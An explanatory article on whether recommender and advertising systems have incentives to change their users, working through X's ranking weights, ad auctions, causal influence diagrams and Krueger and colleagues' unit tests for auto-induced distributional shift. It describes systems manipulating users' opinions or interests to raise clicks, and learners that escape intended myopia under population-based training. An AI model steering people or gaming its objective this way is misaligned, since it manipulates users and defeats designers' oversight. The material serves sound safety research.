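# Do recommender and advertising systems have an incentive to change their users?

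## What do recommender and ad systems optimise, and what would an incentive to change users be?

A recommender system is software that chooses which items, such as posts, videos or products, a website or app shows each user. Advertising systems make the same kind of choice among paid messages. Both estimate how a person will react to each available item and show the items with the best estimates. The companies that run them mostly judge the results by revenue or by engagement, meaning measured user activity such as clicks, viewing time, replies or return visits. A system's objective is the quantity that a company trains or selects it to maximise.

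Users change over time, partly because of what they see. Someone who watches several chess videos may take up chess, and someone who reads one party's posts every morning may come to support that party or get sick of politics. Some of these changes make later clicks more likely, so a system could raise its objective by changing its users as well as by serving their current interests. People disagree about whether existing systems do this and which training methods would lead them to do it.

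### How a feed and an ad slot fill up

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its default feed, "For You". X says that candidate posts come from the accounts a user follows and from a retrieval system that searches posts across the whole network. A single neural network then estimates the probability that the user will like each candidate, reply to it, repost it and so on. The post's final score is a weighted sum of those probabilities. In January 2026 X stated that it had removed every hand-engineered feature and most heuristics, and that it relies on this neural network instead. When there are very many candidates, a model that needs less computation can narrow them down first. In X's older code repository, *the algorithm*, a "light ranker" does this for notifications before a "heavy ranker" estimates whether the user will open and engage with those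 that remain.

X's August 2026 release of its algorithm included the weights for different signals, as Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. According to Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral*, a like counts 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and a report to the moderators −234. Suppose X predicts a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply for one post, and a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply for another. The first scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 and the second 0.02 + 0.25 = 0.27, so the second ranks higher even though fewer people would like it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a report would subtract 0.234 from the second post's score, putting it well below the first. These numbers date quickly because platforms adjust their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm.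 What Does It Tell Us?* observed of an earlier release.

Much advertising relies on behavioural targeting. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2014) defines this as monitoring people's online behaviour and using the results to show them individually targeted ads. In its example, a person who often visits sites about cars and soccer is profiled as a male sports enthusiast. After booking a flight to Amsterdam, that person sees an ad for tickets to an Ajax match.

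Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, set out how a search engine picks the winning ad, using Microsoft's Bing as their case. Each advertiser bids the most it will pay for a click. The system multiplies the bid by its estimate of the probability that this user will click, and the product, the rank-score, stands for the value of showing the ad once. With invented figures and a single slot to fill:

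| Ad | Bid per click | Estimated click probability | Rank-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running shoes | $0.50 | 10% | $0.05 |
| Hotel | $2.00 | 2% | $0.04 |
| Insurance | $3.00 | 1% | $0.03 |

The shoe ad wins despite having the lowest bid. Its advertiser pays $0.40 per click, the smallest bid that would have kept the slot, because $0.40 × 10% equals the hotel's rank-score. The search engine can therefore expect to earn $0.04 each time it shows the ad.

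In this toy auction, whether the system gains from a change in the user depends on its exact objective. Suppose the user becomes more interested in running shoes, so the click probability rises to 12.5% and the system's estimate rises with it. The price per click falls to $0.32, and the expected revenue stays at $0.04. A system that maximises clicks would gain from this change, but one that maximises revenue from this one slot would gain nothing unless interest in the runner-up also rose. Real auctions are more complicated. Bottou and colleagues describe minimum prices for each position and extra terms in the rank-score for ad relevance and user satisfaction. Those terms matter because a site with too many irrelevant ads loses visitors to its competitors.

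These systems can learn what to show in different ways. In supervised learning, the system fits a model to records of past clicks and uses it to predict new ones. A bandit algorithm tries options, records the result of each, and shifts towards those that do best while still testing others. Reinforcement learning also works by trial and reward, but is usually designed to maximise the total reward over a sequence of choices. According to Bottou and colleagues, a bandit algorithm treats the user's situation at the moment of choice as independent of the system's earlier choices, while reinforcement learning treats it as partly a result of them.

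### Behaviour, opinion and preference

These systems record behaviour, such as a person's click on a video attacking a tax plan. An opinion is what the person believes, for example that the plan would raise prices. A preference is what the person wants or values, such as spending less of the evening on politics. The same person can click on the video, disagree with it and wish the feed had offered something else.

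A study of X in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* measured one such gap. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the researchers asked 715 users about 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism. They then compared each person's answers with that person's feed of followed accounts and their algorithmic "For You" feed. The "For You" feed was more likely to include posts that conflicted with a user's stated values than posts that matched them. Ziv Epstein, the study's first author, pointed to replies as an explanation. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports that replies make up under 7% of interactions on X but count far more than likes in the ranking, and that people often reply in anger. In response, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, claimed that the company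 had since boosted predicted replies to friends' posts fifteenfold and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude.

The study compares feeds with the values people report holding, but it does not test whether the feeds changed those values. It does show why a rise in replies or clicks is poor evidence that preferences have changed, since the system may only have found what already provokes people.

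### Two ways to a better score

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. Changing users is an example of what they call auto-induced distributional shift, in which a system's outputs change its own future inputs. Such shifts can be welcome. For example, a device that warns drivers of collisions is meant to make its own predictions false. But in news recommendation, they regard changing users to make them more predictable as a form of cheating, because the system alters the task instead of solving it.

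The user base can change without any individual changing. A news outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones, which then improves the recommender's measured performance. The same readers may also come to react differently. Krueger and colleagues cite the illusory truth effect, in which exposure to a false story makes it seem more accurate, and presume that readers' interest in such stories grows too. A platform that looks only at its average click rate could not tell whether its audience had changed or the same readers were reacting differently.

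Predicting users accurately and maximising clicks are also different objectives. A user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but gives the system no clicks. Predictability helps a system that maximises clicks when it can use its predictions to choose what to recommend. Suppose a user wants sport on half of all days and politics on the other half, in no pattern that the system can detect. With one recommendation a day, the system gets a click about half the time. If the user came to want politics every day, the same system could get a click every day.

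Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the best-known statement of this worry. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he argued that an algorithm that maximises clicks does better by making people's preferences more predictable than by learning what they like and showing it to them, because it can then feed them items they are likely to click on. He thought that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so maximising clicks would push users towards extremes. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) described the same concern as a design problem in which the designers want posts that suit each user's interests, but do not want the algorithm to use polarising content to make the user click more predictably.

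Besides a link between extremity and predictability, Russell's argument needs posts to be able to move people in the required direction, and the training method to connect today's post with clicks days or weeks later. The most obvious doubt is about the training method. Sceptics say that most recommenders only predict the next click, and a system that learns only from the next click is not rewarded for a post's effect on later clicks. The scoring formula that X describes is consistent with this, since each term is the probability of a reaction to the post being scored. Krueger and colleagues accept this reasoning for systems they call myopic, whose training rewards only the result of the present recommendation. Because a shift in users can improve only future performance, it does not increase a myopic system's reward.

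It is harder to say how far this doubt extends, because one platform's published ranking formula does not show what most platforms do, or every way a company tunes its system. Companies also choose between versions of a system by experiment. Bottou and colleagues describe splitting users at random between an old version and a new one and comparing the results over a couple of months, which is long enough for some changes in users to affect which version wins. Krueger and colleagues also found that making a system truly myopic is not as simple as it sounds and depends on the details of training.

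### Incentive, effect and intention

A system has an incentive to change its users when changing them would raise its score. Whether the incentive exists depends on the objective and the users, not on whether the system acts on it. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive "present". They call it "revealed" if the learning method would come to act on it given enough capacity and experience, and "pursued" if the system does act on it. For example, if some kinds of user are easier to predict than others, a recommender scored on accuracy has an incentive to drive the less predictable ones away. A learning method that receives no information about who stays and who leaves will not learn to do this. A method that does receive it may still not learn to, because predicting which posts drive people off may be too hard.

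An effect is an actual change in users, and it can occur without an incentive. Bottou and colleagues note that showing people too many irrelevant ads can train them to ignore ads. The system has then changed its users in a way that reduces its own future clicks.

A system intends to change a user if it chooses an item because of the change the item would cause in the user. One way to test for this is to ask whether the system would have chosen the same item if the item had left the user exactly as before. Intention in this sense does not require consciousness or a plan that anyone could read.

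Suppose a feed's model only predicts replies. The feed puts an angry post at the top because the model gives it the highest chance of a reply. The user becomes a little angrier and replies more often to similar posts over the next month. There is an incentive to make users angrier, since angrier users reply more, and the feed has that effect. But there is no intention, because the feed would have put the post at the top even if it had no effect on the user's temper. The user may be just as badly off without the intention, but a remedy that stops the system from taking account of later replies would not help, because it already ignores them.

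### Causal diagrams and interventions

Tests of this kind depend on what would happen if one thing changed and the rest stayed in place, and causal diagrams help to keep track of this. Each node is a variable, and each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect. For example, an ad system might infer a visitor's age from the name of their browser. If older people more often keep the browser that came with their computer, and age also affects which ads people click, the diagram has arrows from age to browser, from browser to the system's choice of ad, and from both age and ad to the click.

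To intervene on a variable is to set it from outside, overriding its usual causes. Everitt and colleagues write this as do(X = x). The constant x replaces the rule that normally determines X, and everything downstream of X follows from the new value. Observing a visitor's browser gives information about their age, because age is one of the causes of browser choice. Installing the same browser on every visitor's computer would not change their ages, but the system would start to choose ads for the wrong age group.

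A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with special nodes for the system's decision and its objective. In Everitt and colleagues' example, the decision is which posts to show and the objective is clicks. One arrow runs directly from posts to clicks, because people click on what appeals to them. A second path runs from posts to the user's opinion, and from there to clicks. The formal definitions of an incentive build on paths like this second one.

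Whether the diagram shows an effect on the user depends on how much time it covers. Bottou and colleagues first draw ad placement for a single page. The user's intent leads to a search query, the query leads to a set of ads, and the ads and intent together lead to clicks and revenue. Nothing in this diagram affects the user's intent, because it treats each page view as a separate trial with intent as an outside input. When they link the successive pages that one person sees, the diagram shows the ads and clicks on one page indirectly affecting the intent behind the next query.

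## Which facts about a user does an ad system gain by knowing, and which by changing?

Some facts about a user help an ad system choose better ads, and some would raise its profit if they changed. In a causal influence diagram, the pattern of arrows around a variable shows whether the system could gain by knowing it or by changing it. Researchers at DeepMind, the University of Oxford and elsewhere worked out most of the tests for this between 2019 and 2021, building on decision analysis, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. Everitt and colleagues trace the value of information to work by Howard in 1966 and the value of control to work by Shachter in 1986.

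An arrow into the decision node means that the system can observe that variable before it chooses. A policy is a rule that turns what the system observes into a choice, and an optimal policy maximizes the objective's expected value. The diagram contains no numbers. Everitt and colleagues add them by giving every variable except the decision a function of its direct causes and some random noise, and they call the result a structural causal influence model. Whether an incentive exists depends on this model. The tests on the arrows can show only whether some choice of numbers would produce the incentive.

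### An ad system that sees the browser

This illustration uses invented numbers. An ad system shows each visitor either a game ad or an insurance ad and earns 1 for every click. It sees the visitor's browser but not their age. The arrows are:

- age → browser → ad choice
- age → click
- ad choice → click → profit

Half of the visitors are young and half are old.

| Visitors | Share using browser X | Click rate, game ad | Click rate, insurance ad |
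|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 80% | 10% | 2% |
| Old | 30% | 2% | 6% |

A system that has no information about individual visitors would show everyone the game ad, because its expected value is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.060 per visitor, compared with 0.040 for the insurance ad.

Seeing the browser helps the system because browser X is more common among the young. Of every 100 visitors, 55 use X, and 40 of those 55 are young. The system does best by showing X users the game ad, which contributes 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.02 = 0.043. The other 45 visitors are mostly old, so they get the insurance ad, which contributes 0.10 × 0.02 + 0.35 × 0.06 = 0.023. The total is 0.066.

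If the system could see age directly, it would show the game ad to the young and the insurance ad to the old, and earn 0.080. If it could make every visitor young, it would show everyone the game ad and earn 0.100.

### What it pays to know

The value of information of a variable is the difference between the best results the system could achieve with and without observing it. Here the browser is worth 0.066 − 0.060 = 0.006. Age is worth a further 0.014 to a system that already observes the browser. The browser would be worth nothing to a system that already observed age, because it is relevant to clicks only as a clue to age.

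The graphical test first adds an arrow from the variable to the decision if there is none. The variable can have value of information only if it still carries information about the objective, given the system's decision and everything else it observes. Information can travel against the arrows as well as along them, so a visitor's browser helps predict clicks without causing them, because age affects both (browser ← age → click).

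A rule called d-separation determines whether such a path is open. Where one variable causes the next, or one variable causes two others, observing the middle variable closes the path, which is why the browser is useless once the system knows age. Where two variables cause a third, the path is closed until the system observes the third variable or something downstream of it. Suppose that some visitors use an office computer on which their employer chose the browser. Being on an office computer might have nothing to do with age. But once a system sees browser X, knowing whether the visitor is on an office computer helps it estimate their age, because a browser chosen by an employer is a much weaker clue to the visitor's age than one the visitor chose.

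The definition applies only to variables that the decision does not affect. It excludes clicks, for example, because an ad system cannot observe a click before choosing the ad.

A related concept is the response incentive. A variable has one if, under every optimal policy, some intervention on that variable would change the system's choice while the policy stayed the same. The browser has a response incentive because changing a visitor's browser can change the ad. Age has one too, although the system never sees it, because an old visitor, had they been young, might have picked browser X and received the game ad. The test is to delete the arrows into the decision from any observations that add no useful information, then check whether a path still runs along the arrows from the variable to the decision.

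A fact about a person can have value of information without a response incentive, or the reverse. Everitt and colleagues show this with a hypothetical university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades from their high school. In their example, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects grades. Once the model sees the school, knowing race doesn't improve its predictions, so race has no value of information. Yet every optimal prediction responds to race, since a student of another race might have gone to another school. If the university withholds the school from the model, the response incentive disappears, but race gains value of information because the model can no longer use the school in its place. Hiding age from an ad system that sees users' browsers has a similarly limited effect.

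### What it would pay to control

The value of control of a variable is how much better the system could do if it also chose the rule that sets the variable's value. That rule may use only the variable's direct causes. Age has no causes in the illustration, so the system could make everyone young. Its profit would rise from 0.066 to 0.100, a gain of 0.034.

Control of the browser is worth 0.014 because it can make the browser a better clue to age. Browser choice already depends on age, but a new rule could give X to every young visitor and another browser to every old one. The browser would then reveal age exactly, and profit would rise to 0.080. Giving everyone the same browser would remove the clue and return profit to 0.060.

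Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, distinguish these two reasons for wanting control. Their example is a system that uses step counts from a fitness tracker to recommend how many calories to eat, with the aim of improving the user's fitness. Controlling the user's physical activity would improve fitness directly, whereas controlling the tracker's firmware would only make the step count more accurate, which leads to better recommendations. In the diagram, the path from the firmware to the objective runs through the system's own decision. The browser is like the firmware in this respect, and age is like physical activity.

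A variable can have positive value of control only if a path of arrows still leads from it to the objective after we remove the arrows from useless observations to the decision. In the fitness example, the system also sees an estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count alone. The estimate adds no information beyond the count, so its arrow to the decision is removed, and controlling it would be worthless.

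Value of control counts even changes that the system has no way to make. In the ad illustration, controlling a user's age would be worth more than twice as much as controlling their browser, although no ad can change anyone's age. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to bring that about. The paper makes a similar criticism of value of information, since a pilot would benefit from knowing the plane's altitude even if the altitude sensors were beyond repair. It concludes that both concepts overstate the incentives that shape a system's choices. The 2021 paper kept the 2020 paper's replacement for value of control.

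Value of control is still useful because diagrams leave things out. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues point out that a system may find a way to influence a variable that its designers thought was out of reach. They give the example of Super Mario, where the right sequence of moves can make the game environment run arbitrary code. A high value of control on a variable is a reason to check whether the system could influence it in ways the diagram omits.

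### What the system can change to its advantage

A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when its decision can affect its objective through that variable. Carey and colleagues (2020) call this a control incentive. The definition uses a nested counterfactual, meaning one hypothetical inside another.

Let U be the objective, X the variable and o what the system observes before choosing. Let X(d) be the value that X would take if the system chose d. Then U(X(d)) is the value of the objective if X took that value while the system went on making its usual optimal choice. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, in some situation o that can occur and under every optimal policy, some alternative choice d gives

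E[U(X(d)) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

E stands for expected value. We first work out what value X would have had under a different ad. We then give X that value, keep the actual ad in every other respect, and check whether the expected profit changes.

In an introduction for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues make the same comparison with two copies of the decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable in question, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy alone can change the objective's value, there is an incentive to influence that variable.

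The graphical test is whether a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the objective. In the ad illustration, neither age nor browser is on such a path, because no arrow runs to them from the ad choice. A visitor has the same age and browser whichever ad appears, so X(d) equals X and the two sides of the formula are equal. The click is on such a path, since a visitor with browser X has a 7.8% chance of clicking on the game ad and would have a 3.1% chance of clicking on the insurance ad. The system's incentive to influence clicks is harmless, because its purpose is to get them.

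| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.014 | Yes | 0.034 | No |
| Browser | 0.006 | Yes | 0.014 | No |
| Click | Not defined | No | 0.934 | Yes |

So far, the system gains by sorting its visitors. It cannot gain by changing them as long as the diagram ends with a single click.

### A second impression

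Suppose now that each visitor sees two ads for the same game, and that the system chooses only the first. That ad can be plain or a teaser. A plain ad gets a click from 10% of visitors, and the second ad then also gets a click from 10%. A teaser reveals less, so only 6% click on it, but it makes people curious about the game, and 18% click on the second ad. The new arrows are:

- first ad → interest → later click → profit
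- first ad → first click → profit

The plain ad earns 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 in total. The teaser earns 0.06 + 0.18 = 0.24, so a system that maximises the total shows the teaser. To find out whether interest carries an instrumental control incentive, one has to separate the ad that the visitor sees from the interest that an ad leaves behind:

| Ad shown | Interest as the plain ad would leave it | Interest as the teaser would leave it |
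|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.10 + 0.18 = 0.28 |
| Teaser | 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16 | 0.06 + 0.18 = 0.24 |

The teaser is the optimal choice, with a total of 0.24. If the visitor's interest stayed as the plain ad would leave it, the teaser's total would be only 0.16. Because the two totals differ, the system has an incentive to change the visitor's interest. The teaser gets fewer immediate clicks than the plain ad and is optimal only because of its effect on that interest.

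No ad can achieve the 0.28 in the table, because that would require a plain ad that affects interest the way a teaser does. The 0.28 is still used to calculate the value of control, which is what a system would gain if it could set interest separately from the ad. If these are the only two levels of interest, that gain is 0.28 − 0.24 = 0.04.

If the objective counted only the first click, the plain ad would beat the teaser by 0.10 to 0.06, and there would be no path from interest to the objective. The teaser would still make people curious, but the system would gain nothing from their curiosity.

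"Interest" in this example could mean a lasting taste for such games, which is a preference, or a passing readiness to click. The calculation is the same either way, so it shows that the system profits from a change in the visitor, but not whether the visitor now wants something different.

### Incentive without intention

A system must have this incentive to intend to change a user, but having it does not prove that intent. Suppose the teaser raised the later click rate only to 11%. Its total would be 0.17, so the system would show the plain ad, which earns 0.20. Interest would still carry an instrumental control incentive, because a plain ad combined with the interest that a teaser leaves would earn 0.21. The definition requires only that this expected value differ from the plain ad's 0.20, whether or not the system's choice exploits the difference.

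Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, compares the incentive with two formal definitions of intent. Under the first, which follows earlier work by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a system intends its optimal policy's effect on a variable if a worse policy would do at least as well as the optimal one with that effect. Under the second, which is Carey's own, the system intends the effect if the optimal policy would do no better than the worse one with the worse one's effect. In the original example, choosing the teaser meets both conditions. The plain ad with the teaser's effect would earn 0.28, more than the teaser's 0.24, and the teaser with the plain ad's effect would earn 0.16, less than the plain ad's 0.20. In the example with the weaker teaser, choosing the plain ad meets neither condition.

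Carey proves that the test on a diagram's arrows is the same for intent as for the instrumental control incentive, so the two can't be told apart from the diagram alone. Intent also depends on the system's model of the world, whereas the incentive depends on the world itself. A system whose model wrongly predicted that teasers raise interest could intend to raise interest by showing them.

Side effects fail the test for an instrumental control incentive. If the teaser also annoyed visitors, but their annoyance never affected a click that counts towards profit, the system would have no such incentive on annoyance. Carey defines an "impact incentive" to cover these cases. It exists when every optimal policy leaves the variable sufficiently different from how some baseline policy would leave it, whether or not the difference helps the objective. Its test requires only that the variable and the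 objective both lie downstream of the decision. One of Carey's examples is a recommender that shows persuasive videos because users already want to click on them, and changes their preferences without gaining from the change.

### How an ad could change the browser or the audience

Whether the system can profit from changing a visitor's browser depends on which ads it can show. If one of them promotes a browser that allows more tracking, some visitors will install it. The ad cannot change the browser the system has already seen, so the diagram needs a new variable for the browser the visitor uses next time. The diagram then has a path from the ad to the later browser, to what the system knows when it chooses later ads, and to later profit, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on the later browser.

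Suppose tracking through the browser reveals a visitor's age, which raises the profit on each later ad from 0.066 to 0.080. If one viewer in fifty installs the browser and then sees 500 more ads, the expected gain from showing the browser ad is 0.02 × 500 × 0.014 = 0.14. This is about twice the profit from an ordinary ad in the same slot, even if nobody pays for the browser ad. The gain comes entirely from better information, so the visitor's tastes need not change, though the visitor loses some privacy.

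An ad cannot change a person's age, but the ads a site shows can affect who comes back. To include this effect, the diagram needs a variable for the age mix of next month's audience. Its decision should be the policy for choosing ads, because showing one ad to one visitor barely affects the mix. A path can then run from the policy to the age mix and on to later profit.

Whether a system gains from a change in its mix of visitors depends on its objective. With the browser-based policy, the expected profit is 0.084 from a young visitor and 0.048 from an old one. If 20 of the 50 old visitors in every 100 stopped coming, profit per visit would rise from 0.066 to about 0.071, but total profit would fall from 6.60 to 5.64. A system scored on profit per visit would therefore gain from driving old people away, while one scored on total profit would lose. This example doesn't show whether a system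 in training would discover such a gain.

### Published diagrams of feeds and search ads

The diagram of posts, opinion and clicks in Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper has much the same structure as the two-impression illustration. The full diagram distinguishes the user's original opinions from the system's model of them, which the system uses to choose posts, and from the "influenced user opinions" that result from seeing those posts.

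Original opinions play the role that age plays in the ad example, and the system's model of them plays the role of the browser. Both have positive value of control but no instrumental control incentive, because the choice of posts cannot change them. Influenced opinions carry the incentive, as interest does. The paper illustrates the nested counterfactual with a system that shows either political or apolitical posts. The counterfactual is how much a user would click on the system's usual posts if they held the opinions that apolitical posts would have given them. One reason this might differ from the user's actual clicks is that, as the paper suggests, posts that stir strong emotions may make users easier to predict. The arrows allow this effect, but the paper does not test it on users.

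Carey and colleagues (2020) use a similar diagram but specify that clicks are counted over a period of time, so opinions can change during it. They note that the incentive depends on posts influencing opinions and on those opinions influencing the objective. They propose changing the objective, since designers can do little about the influence of posts on opinions.

Bottou and colleagues published their causal model of Bing's ads before these definitions existed, and they did not mark a decision or an objective. The tests still apply if one treats the set of ads on the page as the decision and revenue as the objective. Between the query and the clicks, their single-page model includes the eligible ads, the advertisers' bids and the system's scores, which together determine the ads shown and the price of a click. The user's intent affects both the query and the clicks, and is in the same position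 as age in the illustration. The system would gain from knowing the user's intent and from controlling it, but in this model the choice of ads does not affect it.

Once the pages that one person visits are linked, the ads on one page can affect the intent behind the person's next query, which in turn affects revenue from the next page. That intent can therefore carry an instrumental control incentive. Bottou and colleagues describe two other feedback loops. In the first, advertisers adjust their bids based on what their earlier ads cost and achieved, so those bids can carry the incentive too. In the second, today's ads affect the data available to train the models that score future ads.

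Bottou and colleagues had a statistical reason for modelling each page separately. If every page affects the next, the whole history of the site is a single trial, and they wanted many independent trials to learn from. They call this simplification an isolation assumption and warn that it is true only "up to a point". Each page slightly affects the satisfaction of one user and a few advertisers, and the accumulated effect becomes measurable after a few weeks. They therefore recommend tracking other measures alongside revenue, such as human ratings of ad relevance. The single-page diagram shows no incentive to change users because of an assumption made for convenience, not because they found that users stay the same.

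### What the test can establish

Everitt and colleagues proved that the path test identifies exactly which variables can have an instrumental control incentive. At least one choice of numbers gives a variable this incentive if the diagram has a path from the decision through that variable to the objective, and no choice does if there is no such path. Their proof constructs an example in which each variable on the path copies the one before it. Other numbers may produce no incentive even when there is a path. If the plain ad and the teaser had the same effect on interest, the diagram would still have an arrow from ad to interest, but the system would gain nothing through it. Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) make the same qualification in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, a set of tutorial slides, where they write that a path from recommendations through preferences to reward means that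 "possibly" every optimal policy has the incentive.

The test also does not measure how strong an incentive is. The diagram is the same whether the teaser raises the later click rate to 18% or to 11%, although the system chooses the teaser only in the first case. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot compare the strengths of different incentives. That comparison requires numbers like those in the illustration, which someone would have to estimate by experiment in a real system.

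The result also depends on whether the arrows are correct. Everitt and colleagues argue that many of the arrows follow from how designers build a system and set its objective. An engineer can check the arrow from browser to ad choice by looking up which inputs the model receives, but the arrow from ad to interest follows less from the design. Bottou and colleagues knew how every step on Bing's side worked, but they had to leave open how intent becomes a query and how people decide what to click. The disputed claims about recommender systems mostly concern these arrows on the user's side.

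Carey and colleagues (2020) also warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little if another variable can act as a proxy for it. Suppose the designers of an ad system cut every path through a visitor's interest in games but left one through the hours the visitor spends playing. The system could still have reason to show the same ads, which would also raise the visitor's interest.

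The single-decision definitions also become harder to apply when a system makes many choices. An ad that makes someone curious about chess is useful only if the system later shows chess ads, so the incentive at the first choice depends on the policy for later ones. Carey's 2024 thesis distinguishes incentives that exist under every optimal policy for the other choices from those that exist under only some. The path test can still rule out all of these incentives if one treats the other choices as ordinary variables. Another approach treats the system's whole policy as a single decision, but Everitt and colleagues point out in the working group's introduction that it is then impossible to say which choice an incentive belongs to.

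Finally, the answer can depend on which part of a program one counts as the system. Carey discusses a program that uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. The program learns to estimate the total future reward from each available choice, then picks the choice with the highest estimate. If the diagram shows the whole program, with reward as its objective, the future state of its environment can lie between its choice and its reward, and so can carry an instrumental control incentive. If the diagram shows only the step that picks the highest estimate, with that estimate as the objective, the effect on the future state is a side effect and the incentive disappears. Carey notes that because the program itself is the same, any harmful influence it has may be just as finely tuned to its objective in either case.

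## Which ways of training a system make it act on the incentive?

A recommender can have an incentive to change its users without learning to act on it. Training reinforces the recommendations it credits with good results. The system will therefore learn to choose today's recommendations for their effect on next week's clicks only if the training process connects the two. The learning algorithm may make that connection, or a company may make it by comparing versions of the system and keeping the best one.

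### Credit for one click or for many

Let r(t) be the reward from recommendation number t, for example 1 for a click and 0 for no click. A myopic system learns from r(t) alone. Most reinforcement learning uses the return, which also counts what comes afterwards:

R(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts and the system is myopic. In the earlier example with two impressions, the plain ad has a return of 0.10 + 0.10γ and the teaser 0.06 + 0.18γ, so the teaser has the higher return when γ exceeds 0.5.

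A system can arrive at the teaser without any model of the user's interest. An algorithm called REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, chooses items at random according to a set of probabilities and records what follows. It then adjusts its parameters in proportion to

R(t) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of choosing item a for a user in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to adjust the system's parameters to raise this probability fastest. If people who saw a teaser click more on later ads, those clicks increase R(t) and reinforce showing teasers. With γ = 0, the clicks reinforce only the items shown when they occurred.

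A supervised model that predicts clicks behaves like the γ = 0 case. Its training data pairs each item with the user's reaction to that item. If users change, the new data reflects this and the model adapts, but training does not link the change to any earlier recommendation that may have caused it.

In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive is present in both cases, but only the longer sum reveals it to the learner. Even then, the learner may not act on it, because learning can fail. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes reinforcement learning algorithms as sensitive to their settings and starting points, and liable to settle on poor policies without warning.

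This makes a negative result hard to interpret. If a recommender doesn't change its users, training may not have revealed the incentive to it, or it may be too weak to exploit the incentive. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tests so simple that any learner with a revealed incentive should pursue it. They call them unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on single pieces of code. A learner passes each test if it forgoes gains that come from changing its own future inputs.

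### A prediction test

At each step of the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, and the score is the squared error, so the best prediction for each is zero. But whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly zero at the next step.

Always predicting just above 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on that number and removes all the error on the first. If the first number's variance is normally above 0.25, a learner lowers its total error over time by predicting the second number worse than it could.

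The basic learner, which almost always passed the test, used stochastic gradient descent, a standard method that nudges each prediction to reduce the present error. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a second layer of optimisation that compares whole learners. For this they used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of learners from the best-scoring 20%, then randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the resulting learners often failed the test.

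Each learner still corrected only its current error. The outer loop compared the learners' errors at the last step of each interval, when a learner that had just predicted more than 0.5 had an easier task. Selection made such learners more common, even though the measure of performance had not changed.

### A dilemma against one's own past

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays each round against its own previous move. Its reward depends on both moves:

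| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more in the present round, whatever the previous move was, but cooperating adds 1 to the next round's reward. Always cooperating therefore averages 0 a round, compared with −0.5 for always defecting. Cooperation resembles giving up a click now to have a user who is more likely to click later, so the myopic learner is supposed to defect.

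Learners trained with REINFORCE and γ = 0 defected. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, with populations of up to 1,000, many cooperated. Cooperation was more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusual learner that cooperates. It was also more common with shorter intervals between rounds of selection, because such a learner could be copied more often.

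Some populations failed even when selection took place after every step, too soon for an investment to pay off before the next selection. If one learner in a population of cooperators switches to defecting, it earns 0.5 in that round because its previous move was to cooperate, and selection may copy it. In the next round, its previous move was to defect, so it earns −0.5, the lowest score in the population, and selection overwrites it. Selection favours cooperators because the policy they follow now also produced their present situation.

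Krueger and colleagues checked this explanation with two further algorithms. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised the summed reward over each interval, cooperation appeared only for intervals longer than one step, which confirmed the role of a longer horizon. To isolate the correlation between past and present moves, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning with γ = 0, which estimates only the immediate reward of each move.

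In three of the five Q-learning runs shown in detail, the learner cooperated about 80–90% of the time. A learner that mostly repeats itself usually cooperates after cooperating and defects after defecting. The rewards it records are therefore mostly the table's 0 for cooperating and −0.5 for defecting, so cooperation looks about as good as defection. The learner credits its present move with a reward that its previous move caused.

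This second route led to failures only when the researchers fixed the starting state at "cooperated" and gave the learner an invented memory of defecting after a defection. Otherwise, Q-learning always learned to defect. Even with this setup, only 10 runs failed in a larger set of 30 that included those five. Setting γ to zero therefore doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but the outer loop produced failures under much more ordinary conditions.

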